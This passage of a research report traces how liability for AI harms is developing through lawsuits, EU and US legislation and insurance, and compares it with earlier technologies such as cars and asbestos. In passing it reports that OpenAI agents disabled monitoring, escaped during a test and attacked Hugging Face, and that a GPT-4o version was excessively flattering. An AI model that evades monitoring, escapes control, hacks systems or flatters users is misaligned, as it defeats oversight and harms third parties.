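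The state also uses OpenAI's safety reports as evidence, including one from October disclosing that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. If plaintiffs regularly cite such reports in complaints, AI developers may write fewer of them, much as companies that suffer data breaches let lawyers limit what investigators write down.

### Developers and deployers

OpenAI and Character Technologies build their own models and run the chatbots the public uses, so they are both developers and deployers. The suits against them do not resolve whether a developer is liable when another company puts its model into a product.

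A company that deploys a chatbot has few defenses when the chatbot gives customers wrong information. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family, and its answer misstated the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal applied the ordinary law of careless statements, much as American courts had applied ordinary negligence law to the first drivers.

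The ruling on Google in *Garcia* is the best American precedent against a developer that did not run the product. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and helped integrate it into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company behind the app. Publishing similar technology would not have been enough for component liability. A developer that sells standard access to a model and does not help design the customer's product would therefore have a better defense than Google had.

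AI agents, which act as well as write, make it harder to identify the responsible company. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that under federal hacking law, it is a person, never the AI agent, who gains access to a computer. Techdirt's *Negligence stories* observes that the hard part is deciding which person. That difficulty does not arise in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI built the agents and was running them.

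### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a car crash has already produced the kind of verdict that chatbot plaintiffs want. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driving system on. When he dropped his phone and reached for it, the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

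Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla could still appeal.

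The jury found the driver twice as much at fault as Tesla, but Tesla still owed about $243 million. Misuse by a user can therefore reduce a developer's share of liability without removing it. But in a case like *Raine*, the person accused of misuse is also the victim, so his share of the fault would reduce his own family's award. That reduction is still milder than the effect of contributory negligence, which defeated Clarence Borel's negligence claim entirely.

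*Benavides* was not quick. Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, almost ten years before the verdict, and had won earlier trials in California.

### Pirated books and fixed damages

Authors got money from an AI developer much sooner than injured people did. In August 2024 three writers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a legal form of copying, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. The next month he allowed the case to proceed as a class action. In September, a little over a year after the suit was filed, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

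The Copyright Act made this possible by letting the owner of a registered copyright choose damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. For 480,000 books, the minimum comes to $360 million and the maximum to $72 billion. Once Alsup certified the class, Anthropic faced a possible award that few companies could survive. Copyright owners who choose these damages don't have to prove any loss, whereas each family in the ChatGPT cases must prove what caused one person's death.

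The settlement also changed Anthropic's practices, because the company agreed to destroy the pirated files. But it did not restrict training on legally bought books, and Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on the question of training.

### Changes to chatbots

Character.AI announced new safety measures around the time Garcia's suit became public in October 2024, including a message directing users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line. In November 2025 it stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, without crediting the suits. But the suits had generated much of that news. The company settled five of them about six weeks after the ban, then issued a joint statement with the plaintiffs' lawyers promising to keep working on youth safety. The settlement terms are undisclosed,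 so outsiders cannot tell whether they require any particular change.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about improving its safeguards. The company wrote that it was sharing its plans earlier than intended because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. A month later it introduced parental controls, including limits on hours of use and alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in serious distress. Such features take time to build, so the suit more likely sped up work on them than caused OpenAI to start it.

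Some product changes had causes other than lawsuits. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after users complained and before any family had sued. GPT-4o was the model at issue in many of the suits, but when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the company said that hardly anyone still chose it. Snap had given the same reason for dropping its speed filter.

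Court orders would be better evidence, but so far they have been narrow. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge temporarily barred OpenAI from restoring the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She had sued only the week before. The order affected one user, whose account OpenAI had already suspended.

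### The milestones so far

| Milestone | Date | Years from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First suit | June 2023, *Walters*, over a false statement; October 2024, *Garcia*, over a death | less than 1; about 2 |
| First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | None confirmed; May 2025, *Garcia*, if later courts rely on it | more than 4; about 2.5 |
| Mass claims | February 2026, grouping of the ChatGPT suits | about 3 |
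| Settled rule | None by December 2026 | more than 4 |
| Design response | September 2025, ChatGPT's parental controls, with liability a probable but unproven cause | about 3 |

The date for mass claims relies on a loose definition, since it counts twelve suits as enough, while thousands are pending against social media companies. Using the October suits by eight states instead would move the date only to about four years. The entry for *Garcia* is also doubtful, because the ruling came from a trial judge and the case settled before a higher court could review it. A more authoritative ruling could come from California's First District Court of Appeal, which will hear appeals from the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

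## Statutes, federal preemption and insurance for AI harm

A legislature can decide in one vote a question that might take courts years, such as whether a chatbot is a product. The European Union has voted that software is a product, and member states must apply the new rule from December 9, 2026. Congress has considered bills that would do the same, and others that would displace state AI laws. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which affects whether defendants can pay.

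### Software as a product in Europe

Europe has had product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, but they left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers all commercial software, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares anyone who sells an AI tool under the new rules to a kettle manufacturer, who is strictly liable. While the seller controls the software, it can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update.

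Suppose an AI system that calculates insulin doses gives a patient far too much insulin. She must prove that the system was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the system was defective. It must also presume a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

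Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even with the company's documents, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

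The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that the victim does not use solely for work, and the loss of personal files. Victims of property damage no longer have to bear the first €500. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

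Developers whose models run inside other companies' products can also be liable, because the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Neither company can use a contract to avoid liability to the victim. But a developer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has abolished that defense. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a company could argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice is only information. European courts would then have to separate design from content, much as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*.

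A victim generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. France passed its law under the 1985 directive ten years late. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so several years may pass before a high court interprets them.

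### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on the same day as the product rules. It covered fault-based lawsuits and could have helped with losses the product rules leave out, such as discrimination by a hiring system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. If a claimant proved that a company had broken certain duties of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output.

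The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability law, but Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The Act mostly sets safety duties for regulators to enforce and does not give injured people a right to damages.

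The product liability directive would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and the directive makes companies liable only for products they have put on the market. It also excludes most of what a business loses in a hack. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, therefore wants the new law to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) likewise connects the renewed debate to incidents before commercial release.

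### Bills in Congress that would let people sue

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

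Plaintiffs who challenge a design would usually have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, as the Raine family already alleges. A jury could also infer a defect without identifying it if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That rule would have fit the case of Helen Henningsen, whose Plymouth was too badly damaged for anyone to tell what had failed.

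The AI LEAD Act would shift liability from deployers toward developers. A judge would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. Software makers have long used contract terms to limit their liability, and the act would bar AI developers from doing so unreasonably. It would also apply to injuries that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterward.

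The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists endorsements from two groups that represent plaintiffs in the chatbot suits. One supporter, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the bill would prevent a repeat of Section 230. But the bill's text does not mention Section 230, so developers could still raise it as a defense. They could also argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech, since a statute cannot override the First Amendment.

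In June 2026 BillTrack50 listed five sponsors for the act and no action since the Senate referred it to committee the day it was introduced. The act will expire with the current Congress in early January, when Durbin also retires.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a newer, narrower bill on hacking by AI agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on October 1, 2026, and a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes its terms. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Federal and state attorneys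 general could bring cases against both.

Prosecutors now have difficulty with attacks that no human intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm thought existing tort law could adapt to AI but still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

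A week later Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for people who never used a product to sue its developer. One such person is the owner of a server that somebody else's agent attacks. The bill would presumably also weaken OpenAI's best defense in the shooting cases, that it owed strangers no duty.

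### State laws and who can use them

Many AI laws don't give injured people the right to sue. They require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, and only the state can punish a violation.

| State law | Effect | Can an injured person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | No, but it helps in suits under other laws |
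| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Requires companion chatbots to have safeguards, including a plan for users who mention suicide | Yes, for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
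| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires large developers to write safety plans and report incidents | No; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

AB 316 applies to companies that develop, modify or use AI. They may still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The law may change few outcomes, since Air Canada lost under ordinary law with much the same argument that AB 316 bars. SB 243 could matter more because it provides fixed damages. These made the pirated-books suit dangerous to Anthropic, though users suing under SB 243 must still show that a violation injured them.

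Reporting laws can still lead to liability indirectly, as the data breach notification laws did. An incident report could show plaintiffs that a developer knew of a danger.

States have also considered much stronger rules. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable when their systems injure non-users, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. Developers could be liable even if they had taken considerable care. A California proposal, SB 813, would instead have shielded developers that met standards set by private bodies.

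The AI Frontiers commentary argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set such rules, and that fifty state regimes would burden small companies most. The concern about expertise is reasonable, but the concern about fifty regimes is less convincing for injury law, because carmakers and device manufacturers have sold nationwide for decades under tort rules that differ by state.

### Attempts to override state law

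In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

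Neither step can displace a state law by itself, because the president cannot repeal state laws and an agency needs authority from Congress to preempt them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this objection at each stage, and it is probably right. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado faced suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and in May 2026, before any court had decided whether its AI Act was valid, it replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices.

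Congress can preempt state AI laws. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages that would preempt state AI frameworks and replace them with broad new liability for developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Grande, 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

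In September, Senate negotiators discussed another exchange, a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Ya Libnan 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). If only the government could enforce the duty, victims would get no compensation from it, and whether they gained or lost would depend on whether their state claims survived.

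The June draft became the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would expressly preserve generally applicable law, which should include negligence and products liability. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan proposed also letting states keep any rule more protective than the federal one.

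Such wording matters because courts can read a preemption clause broadly, as the Supreme Court did for medical devices in *Riegel*. Even an exception for injury suits, like the one in the 1966 car safety act, may not protect those suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal agency approved particular AI safeguards, developers could make a similar argument.

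Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws much less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill, and it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law. Congress has passed few AI laws so far. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images posted without consent.

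### What insurers cover

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies usually do not mention AI, so a company whose chatbot harms a customer may be covered for a risk that its insurer did not consider when setting the premium.

Insurers have begun to remove that cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to use. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It could leave a company without cover for a death like Sewell Setzer's or a false accusation like the one against Mark Walters. A narrower exclusion removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third is for policies that cover a company's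 products and finished work. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions. It applies to almost any use of AI.

Insurers are cautious about AI because they have little claims history and because many losses could occur at once. A car insurer can estimate next year's claims from millions of past accidents, and one driver's crash does not cause another's. A flaw in a widely used model could injure customers of thousands of companies in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

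Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla, a specialist firm, arranges policies through the Lloyd's of London market. Both lack a long claims record, so they set prices partly by testing the model. An Armilla policy might pay if a chatbot that answered 95% of questions correctly during testing later fell to 85% and caused a loss. Such a policy may not protect a buyer whose system was dangerous from the start. Cyber insurance grew in a similar way, and Verisk's standard forms began excluding data breaches from general liability policies in 2014.

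AI developers have much less insurance than they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors. According to the same report, both companies had considered using investors' money to settle claims. The largest developers can probably pay moderate judgments themselves, but a small deployer whose insurance excludes AI may resemble the uninsured drivers of the 1920s, whose victims usually collected nothing. Massachusetts responded by making car insurance compulsory, but the AI LEAD Act would not require developers or deployers to carry insurance.

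## Why some liability regimes formed faster than others

Victims of careless drivers won a lasting ruling five years after the first American cars went on sale, while insulators who breathed asbestos dust waited more than sixty years for one. The table below lists the lags for all the cases, in years from wide deployment. "More than" means the milestone had not been reached by December 2026. A question mark means the date is open to dispute, or that liability may not have caused the change.

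| Defendants and starting year | First suit | First lasting ruling for plaintiffs | Mass claims | Settled rule | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, 1896 | 3 | 5 | about 30 | about 39 | no clear example |
| Carmakers, 1896 | 16 at most | 20 (?) for manufacture; 72 for crash design | about 70 | about 90 | 82 (?) |
| Asbestos producers, 1910 | 19, by employees; 56, by an insulator | 63 | about 68 | about 75 | about 68 (?) |
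| Maker of the Dalkon Shield, 1971 | 3 at most | 13 at most | 4 | 18 | 13 (?) |
| Companies that lost data, 1995 | 10 at most | 16 for the cost of precautions; 23 for a duty of care | 12 | more than 31 | 24 at most (?) |
| Social media companies, 2004 | about 2 at most | 17 | 18 | more than 22 | 17 (?); 22 |
| Chatbot companies, 2022 | less than 1 | more than 4, or about 2.5 (?) if *Garcia* lasts | about 3 (?) | more than 4 | about 3 (?) |

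The starting years are not fully comparable, which distorts the lags. Hardly anyone owned a car in 1896, whereas ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users within three years, so counting from 1896 makes the lags for cars look too long compared with those for AI. Mass claims over data breaches took 4 years instead of 12 if counted from 2003, when companies first had to announce breaches.

People sued within about three years over the Dalkon Shield, social media and chatbots. Liability rules, however, are not settling any faster, since none of the three digital technologies has settled rules yet. That may only be because these technologies are young. Asbestos law took about 75 years to settle, and social media has existed for only 22.

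The table's seven rows are too few to separate seven explanations, because most of the technologies differ in several ways at once. The best evidence comes from comparing pairs within a single technology, where fewer other things differ. These comparisons suggest that the fit of existing law mostly affects how soon the first ruling comes, while publicity and grouping affect when mass claims begin.

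### Old rules and statutory shields

Drivers and carmakers are the best pair for testing whether liability forms faster when an existing rule fits, because both were sued over the same machine in the same courts. Ordinary negligence law already covered a man whose steam carriage frightened a horse. Carmakers could first invoke the privity rule and later argue that crashing is not a car's intended use. They became liable for careless manufacture 15 years after drivers became liable, and for designs that failed to protect people in crashes 67 years after. If Lahav is right that courts often ignored privity, the 15-year gap shrinks, but the 67-year gap is unaffected. The 67-year gap may also be partly due to most crashes being a driver's fault, which gave victims less reason to think about the manufacturer.

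*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that the general rules of tort, contract and criminal law can handle AI as they handled earlier inventions, and that legislatures should mostly let judges adapt them. The early cases against drivers support this argument. Asbestos is harder to reconcile with it, because it shows that gradual adaptation by judges can take longer than a working life. Insulators could sue under general tort rules, but they rarely had a realistic chance of winning until judges adopted strict liability in the 1960s.

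Data breaches suggest that a familiar rule doesn't always bring quick results. Negligence seems to fit the conduct of a company that leaves personal files unprotected, but courts still disagree about these suits because the rule doesn't fit the injury. A stolen license number is very different from physical harm such as a broken leg.

Medical devices provide the clearest test of whether a statutory shield reduces lawsuits. After *Riegel*, suits over devices with premarket approval fell relative to suits over high-risk devices that the FDA had only cleared through 510(k), although the same industry made both. In social media, complaints about age checks failed in 2008 but survived in 2023, although the core text of Section 230 had not changed. The strength of a shield therefore depends heavily on how judges interpret the statute.

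Liability law can form slowly even when no statute protects defendants. Claims over crash design took the longest of all to succeed, though no statute protected carmakers from them. When a statute does protect some defendants, it can redirect suits instead of stopping them. Workers' compensation laws protected the employers of asbestos insulators, so the insulators sued the manufacturers.

### Slow diseases and uncertain causes

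Liability law formed faster for the Dalkon Shield than for asbestos, and access to strict liability explains the gap better than how soon injuries appeared. Both were physical products whose makers had early warnings of the danger. The first lasting rulings took at most 13 years for the Dalkon Shield and at most 63 for asbestos. The Dalkon Shield did hurt most of its victims sooner, within a few years rather than a few decades. But Carie Palmer could claim strict liability for her Dalkon Shield injury from the start, an option asbestos workers did not initially have. Crash design also counts against latency as an explanation, because liability law formed slowly there even though people hurt in crashes know it at once.

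Latency, the delay between using a product and being injured by it, affects how long claims continue more than how fast the law forms. *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations*, a report from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, compares 26 large product injury litigations using data through 1998. It found that medical device cases are easier to contain because the injury usually comes soon after use. Claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, were nearly finished by 1998, while people still file new asbestos suits today.

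Plaintiffs must prove both general causation, that a product can cause the illness at all, and specific causation, that it made this particular person ill. According to the Federal Judicial Center, general causation was clear in 14 of the 26 litigations. It stayed unclear, even after years in court, for the morning sickness drug Bendectin, the herbicide Agent Orange and computer keyboards blamed for strain injuries. The center says this is why those litigations did not mature, meaning they did not reach the point where both sides knew roughly what a claim was worth. More than 10 million people were exposed to Bendectin, about 2,100 made claims, and the suits died out after a run of defense verdicts.

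Among the five technologies, the closest test of how much the need to prove causation matters comes from two kinds of plaintiff who sued Meta. States accusing the company of deception did not have to prove that Instagram made any particular child ill, and they obtained a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion. A young woman who had to prove what had harmed her won $6 million from Meta and YouTube, and Meta has appealed. The comparison is imperfect because states can also collect a penalty for every violation.

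Doubt about causation does not always prevent payment, because a company may settle a dangerous lawsuit long before anyone knows whether it would have lost. The manufacturers of Agent Orange settled for $180 million while it was still unclear whether the herbicide had caused the veterans' illnesses. Silicone breast implants drew about 440,000 claims, more than the Dalkon Shield, although their link to immune disease was uncertain.

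### Grouping, publicity and money

Grouping similar lawsuits in one court can bring mass claims forward, but mass claims can also arrive without it. One data breach can produce thousands of similar claims, and the federal suits over the TJX breach went to one court four years before breach victims won a lasting ruling. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused several times to group the federal asbestos cases and did so only in 1991, 18 years after *Borel*. By then, asbestos litigation had already matured.

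Grouping suits also does not make a weak case strong. The Federal Judicial Center found no consistent pattern in the 15 litigations that the panel grouped. Plaintiffs did badly against the makers of Bendectin and the contraceptive implant Norplant even after the panel combined their suits. RAND's *Understanding Mass Personal Injury Litigation* (1995) expressed similar doubts about proposals to streamline mass suits, because they did not directly address the underlying uncertainty.

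Trying cases together had a clearer effect. *Explaining the Flood of Asbestos Litigation* (White 2002) examines courts where judges tried to clear huge backlogs by encouraging mass settlements. Some judges held "bouquet" trials, in which a jury heard a few cases picked from a large group. White found that such methods shifted trial results toward plaintiffs, which encouraged lawyers to file more claims in the same courts. The added claims may have made the backlogs longer.

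Grouping claims also brings in people who would never have sued. Francis McGovern, a law professor, used "elasticity" to mean a litigation's capacity to draw in a much larger share of the exposed population than ordinary accidents do. Hensler (2021), in *Improving Our Understanding of Mass Claims*, treats asbestos as the model case. But the Federal Judicial Center estimated that only 1% to 3% of people exposed to asbestos made claims, compared with about 11% of American Dalkon Shield users and 22% of women with breast implants. Every product litigation with a share above 10% had gone through some form of grouped proceeding, often with notices that invited people to claim. These are shares of everyone exposed, not just those injured. At least 21 million people had been exposed to asbestos, so its low share does not mean that few victims claimed.

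Federal lawsuits grew much more for some products than for others. *"Litigation Explosion" Questioned*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, attributes 60% of the growth in federal product liability suits between 1976 and 1986 to asbestos. The Dalkon Shield and Bendectin together account for about 1%. Most Dalkon Shield claimants responded to a bankruptcy notice and never filed a lawsuit.

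Galasso and Luo's comparison of public and hidden injury reports on medical devices isolates the effect of information better than any of the famous leaks. Internal company documents tend to matter later. In the asbestos suits, they contributed little to the first ruling but helped bring punitive damages and settlements afterward. White (2019), in *Mass Tort Litigation*, lists concealment as one of many reasons the asbestos litigation grew so large, along with the severity of the diseases, legal changes that favored plaintiffs and the number of possible plaintiffs and defendants. For social media, the causes cannot be separated because Frances Haugen's leak came only four months after *Lemmon*.

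Defendants' ability to pay had its most obvious effect in car accident cases. In the Columbia study, permanently disabled victims were far more likely to receive some compensation when the driver had insurance, although the same negligence rule applied to every driver. But courts had established that rule long before most drivers had insurance, so a rule can form even where few defendants can pay. A rich defendant does not ensure that plaintiffs succeed either. Of the 22 litigations in which the Federal Judicial Center could judge ability to pay, 19, including Bendectin, involved at least one company that could easily afford judgments.

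### Graham's five themes

*Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (Graham 2012) describes five patterns in how tort law adapts to inventions, drawn from cars, airplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. These patterns can be checked against the other technologies in the table.

1. **The first cases may be untypical, yet their rules last.** *Zeran* is a striking example. A dispute over prank T-shirt advertisements on a 1990s online service helped decide, for more than two decades, whether parents could sue over the design of social networks. *Borel* is a counterexample, because Borel's work and illness were much like those of thousands of later plaintiffs.

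2. **Courts rely on analogies of form that wear badly.** Judges compared online services to newspapers and bookshops, neither of which picks out videos for a ten-year-old. Webb (2016), in *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles*, objects in the same way to comparing driverless cars with elevators. An elevator follows one path and makes no complex decisions, and anyone who distrusts it can take the stairs. A pedestrian cannot avoid other people's cars so easily.

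3. **An invention's unreasonable risks are hard to separate from its benefits.** This is true of social media, where one feed may comfort one teenager and harm another. It is not true of the Dalkon Shield, because other IUDs worked without its dangerous string.

4. **Early adopters have more trouble identifying and winning claims than later users.** Asbestos workers of the 1930s and the girl who sued MySpace both fit. Connie Deemer does not, since she won the first Dalkon Shield trial about four years after the device went on sale nationally.

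5. **Uncertainty about whether a claim exists leads to a long shortage of claims.** Asbestos fits again. Data breaches fit only on the surface, because before 2003 most victims did not know that they had anything to sue over. Social media and chatbots do not fit at all.

The fifth theme probably fails for recent technologies because law firms that sue over one product can now move quickly to the next, as some did from Meta to chatbot companies, and reuse much of their argument. Appellate rulings remain scarce because defendants often settle first. This scarcity makes Graham's first theme more important, since there are fewer competing rulings for each early one.

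### Gifford's four variables

Gifford's model predicts whether courts and legislatures will choose negligence, strict liability, or a no-fault scheme with limited payments. It uses four variables: how often a technology injures people, how severely, how hard the claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is to society.

The extra liability a technology creates is the number of additional paid claims multiplied by their average size. More victims or worse injuries create sympathy and demands for compensation, but also fear that liability will ruin a useful industry. Difficulty of proof pushes toward dropping the requirement to show fault, with strict liability the likely result when claims are large and a no-fault scheme when they are small compared with the trouble of proving them. Social utility usually pushes toward keeping the fault requirement.

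Three of these variables resemble Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size (B < P × L). Gifford applies the same considerations to a whole wave of technology instead of one person's conduct.

The model predicts the law on data breaches fairly well, though Gifford did not use them to build it. Breaches are frequent, the loss per person is usually small, and tracing that loss to one company is very hard. The model therefore predicts a no-fault scheme with limited payments. California's fixed damages are close to this, though victims must still show that the company lacked reasonable security.

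The model does worse on social media. Severe injuries that are hard to prove should have led toward strict liability, but the Los Angeles judge dismissed the strict liability claims and kept the negligence claims. Because the model's variables have no fixed weights, it can be made to fit almost any result. Here, one could say that the apps' usefulness outweighed the difficulty of proof. Gifford accepts that weighing the variables is a political choice. Nineteenth-century courts chose negligence for dangerous machines, for example, but a few decades later legislatures chose workers' compensation for much the same machines.

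The model also leaves out the result in two of the cases here, Section 230 and *Riegel*, which was almost no liability. Neither fits easily among the three rules. The model is about which rule wins, so it offers little help in predicting how long the choice will take.

### How AI scores

AI's harms differ too much for a single score, so the table treats three kinds separately: injuries to people who use chatbots, damage by AI agents (such as the break-in at Hugging Face), and large-scale harm (such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down hospitals across a country). "Faster" and "slower" are judgments about whether each factor is likely to make liability law form more quickly or more slowly.

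| Factor | Chatbot injuries | Damage by agents | Large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon injury appears | Faster: often within months | Faster: often within days | Faster after the event, but nobody can sue for damages before it |
| Proof of cause | Slower: suicide has many causes | Mixed: good if someone kept logs | Slower: attackers and other companies may share the blame |
| Fit of old rules | Mixed: negligence fits, but product status is unsettled | Mixed: hacking laws often require intent, and tort law often excludes financial loss | Slower: duties to strangers are uncertain |
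| Statutory shield | Mixed: Section 230 probably gives weak protection | Faster: no clear shield so far | Mixed: Congress could create one afterward |
| Grouping of claims | Mixed: one California proceeding, but different deaths | Mixed: depends on whether one flaw hurts many victims | Faster: many victims of one event |
| Internal documents | Faster: chat records and staff warnings | Faster: published safety reports | Mixed: investigations may help, but secrecy may not |
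| Ability to pay | Faster: the main defendants are large | Mixed: small operators may lack cover | Slower: losses may exceed any company's assets |

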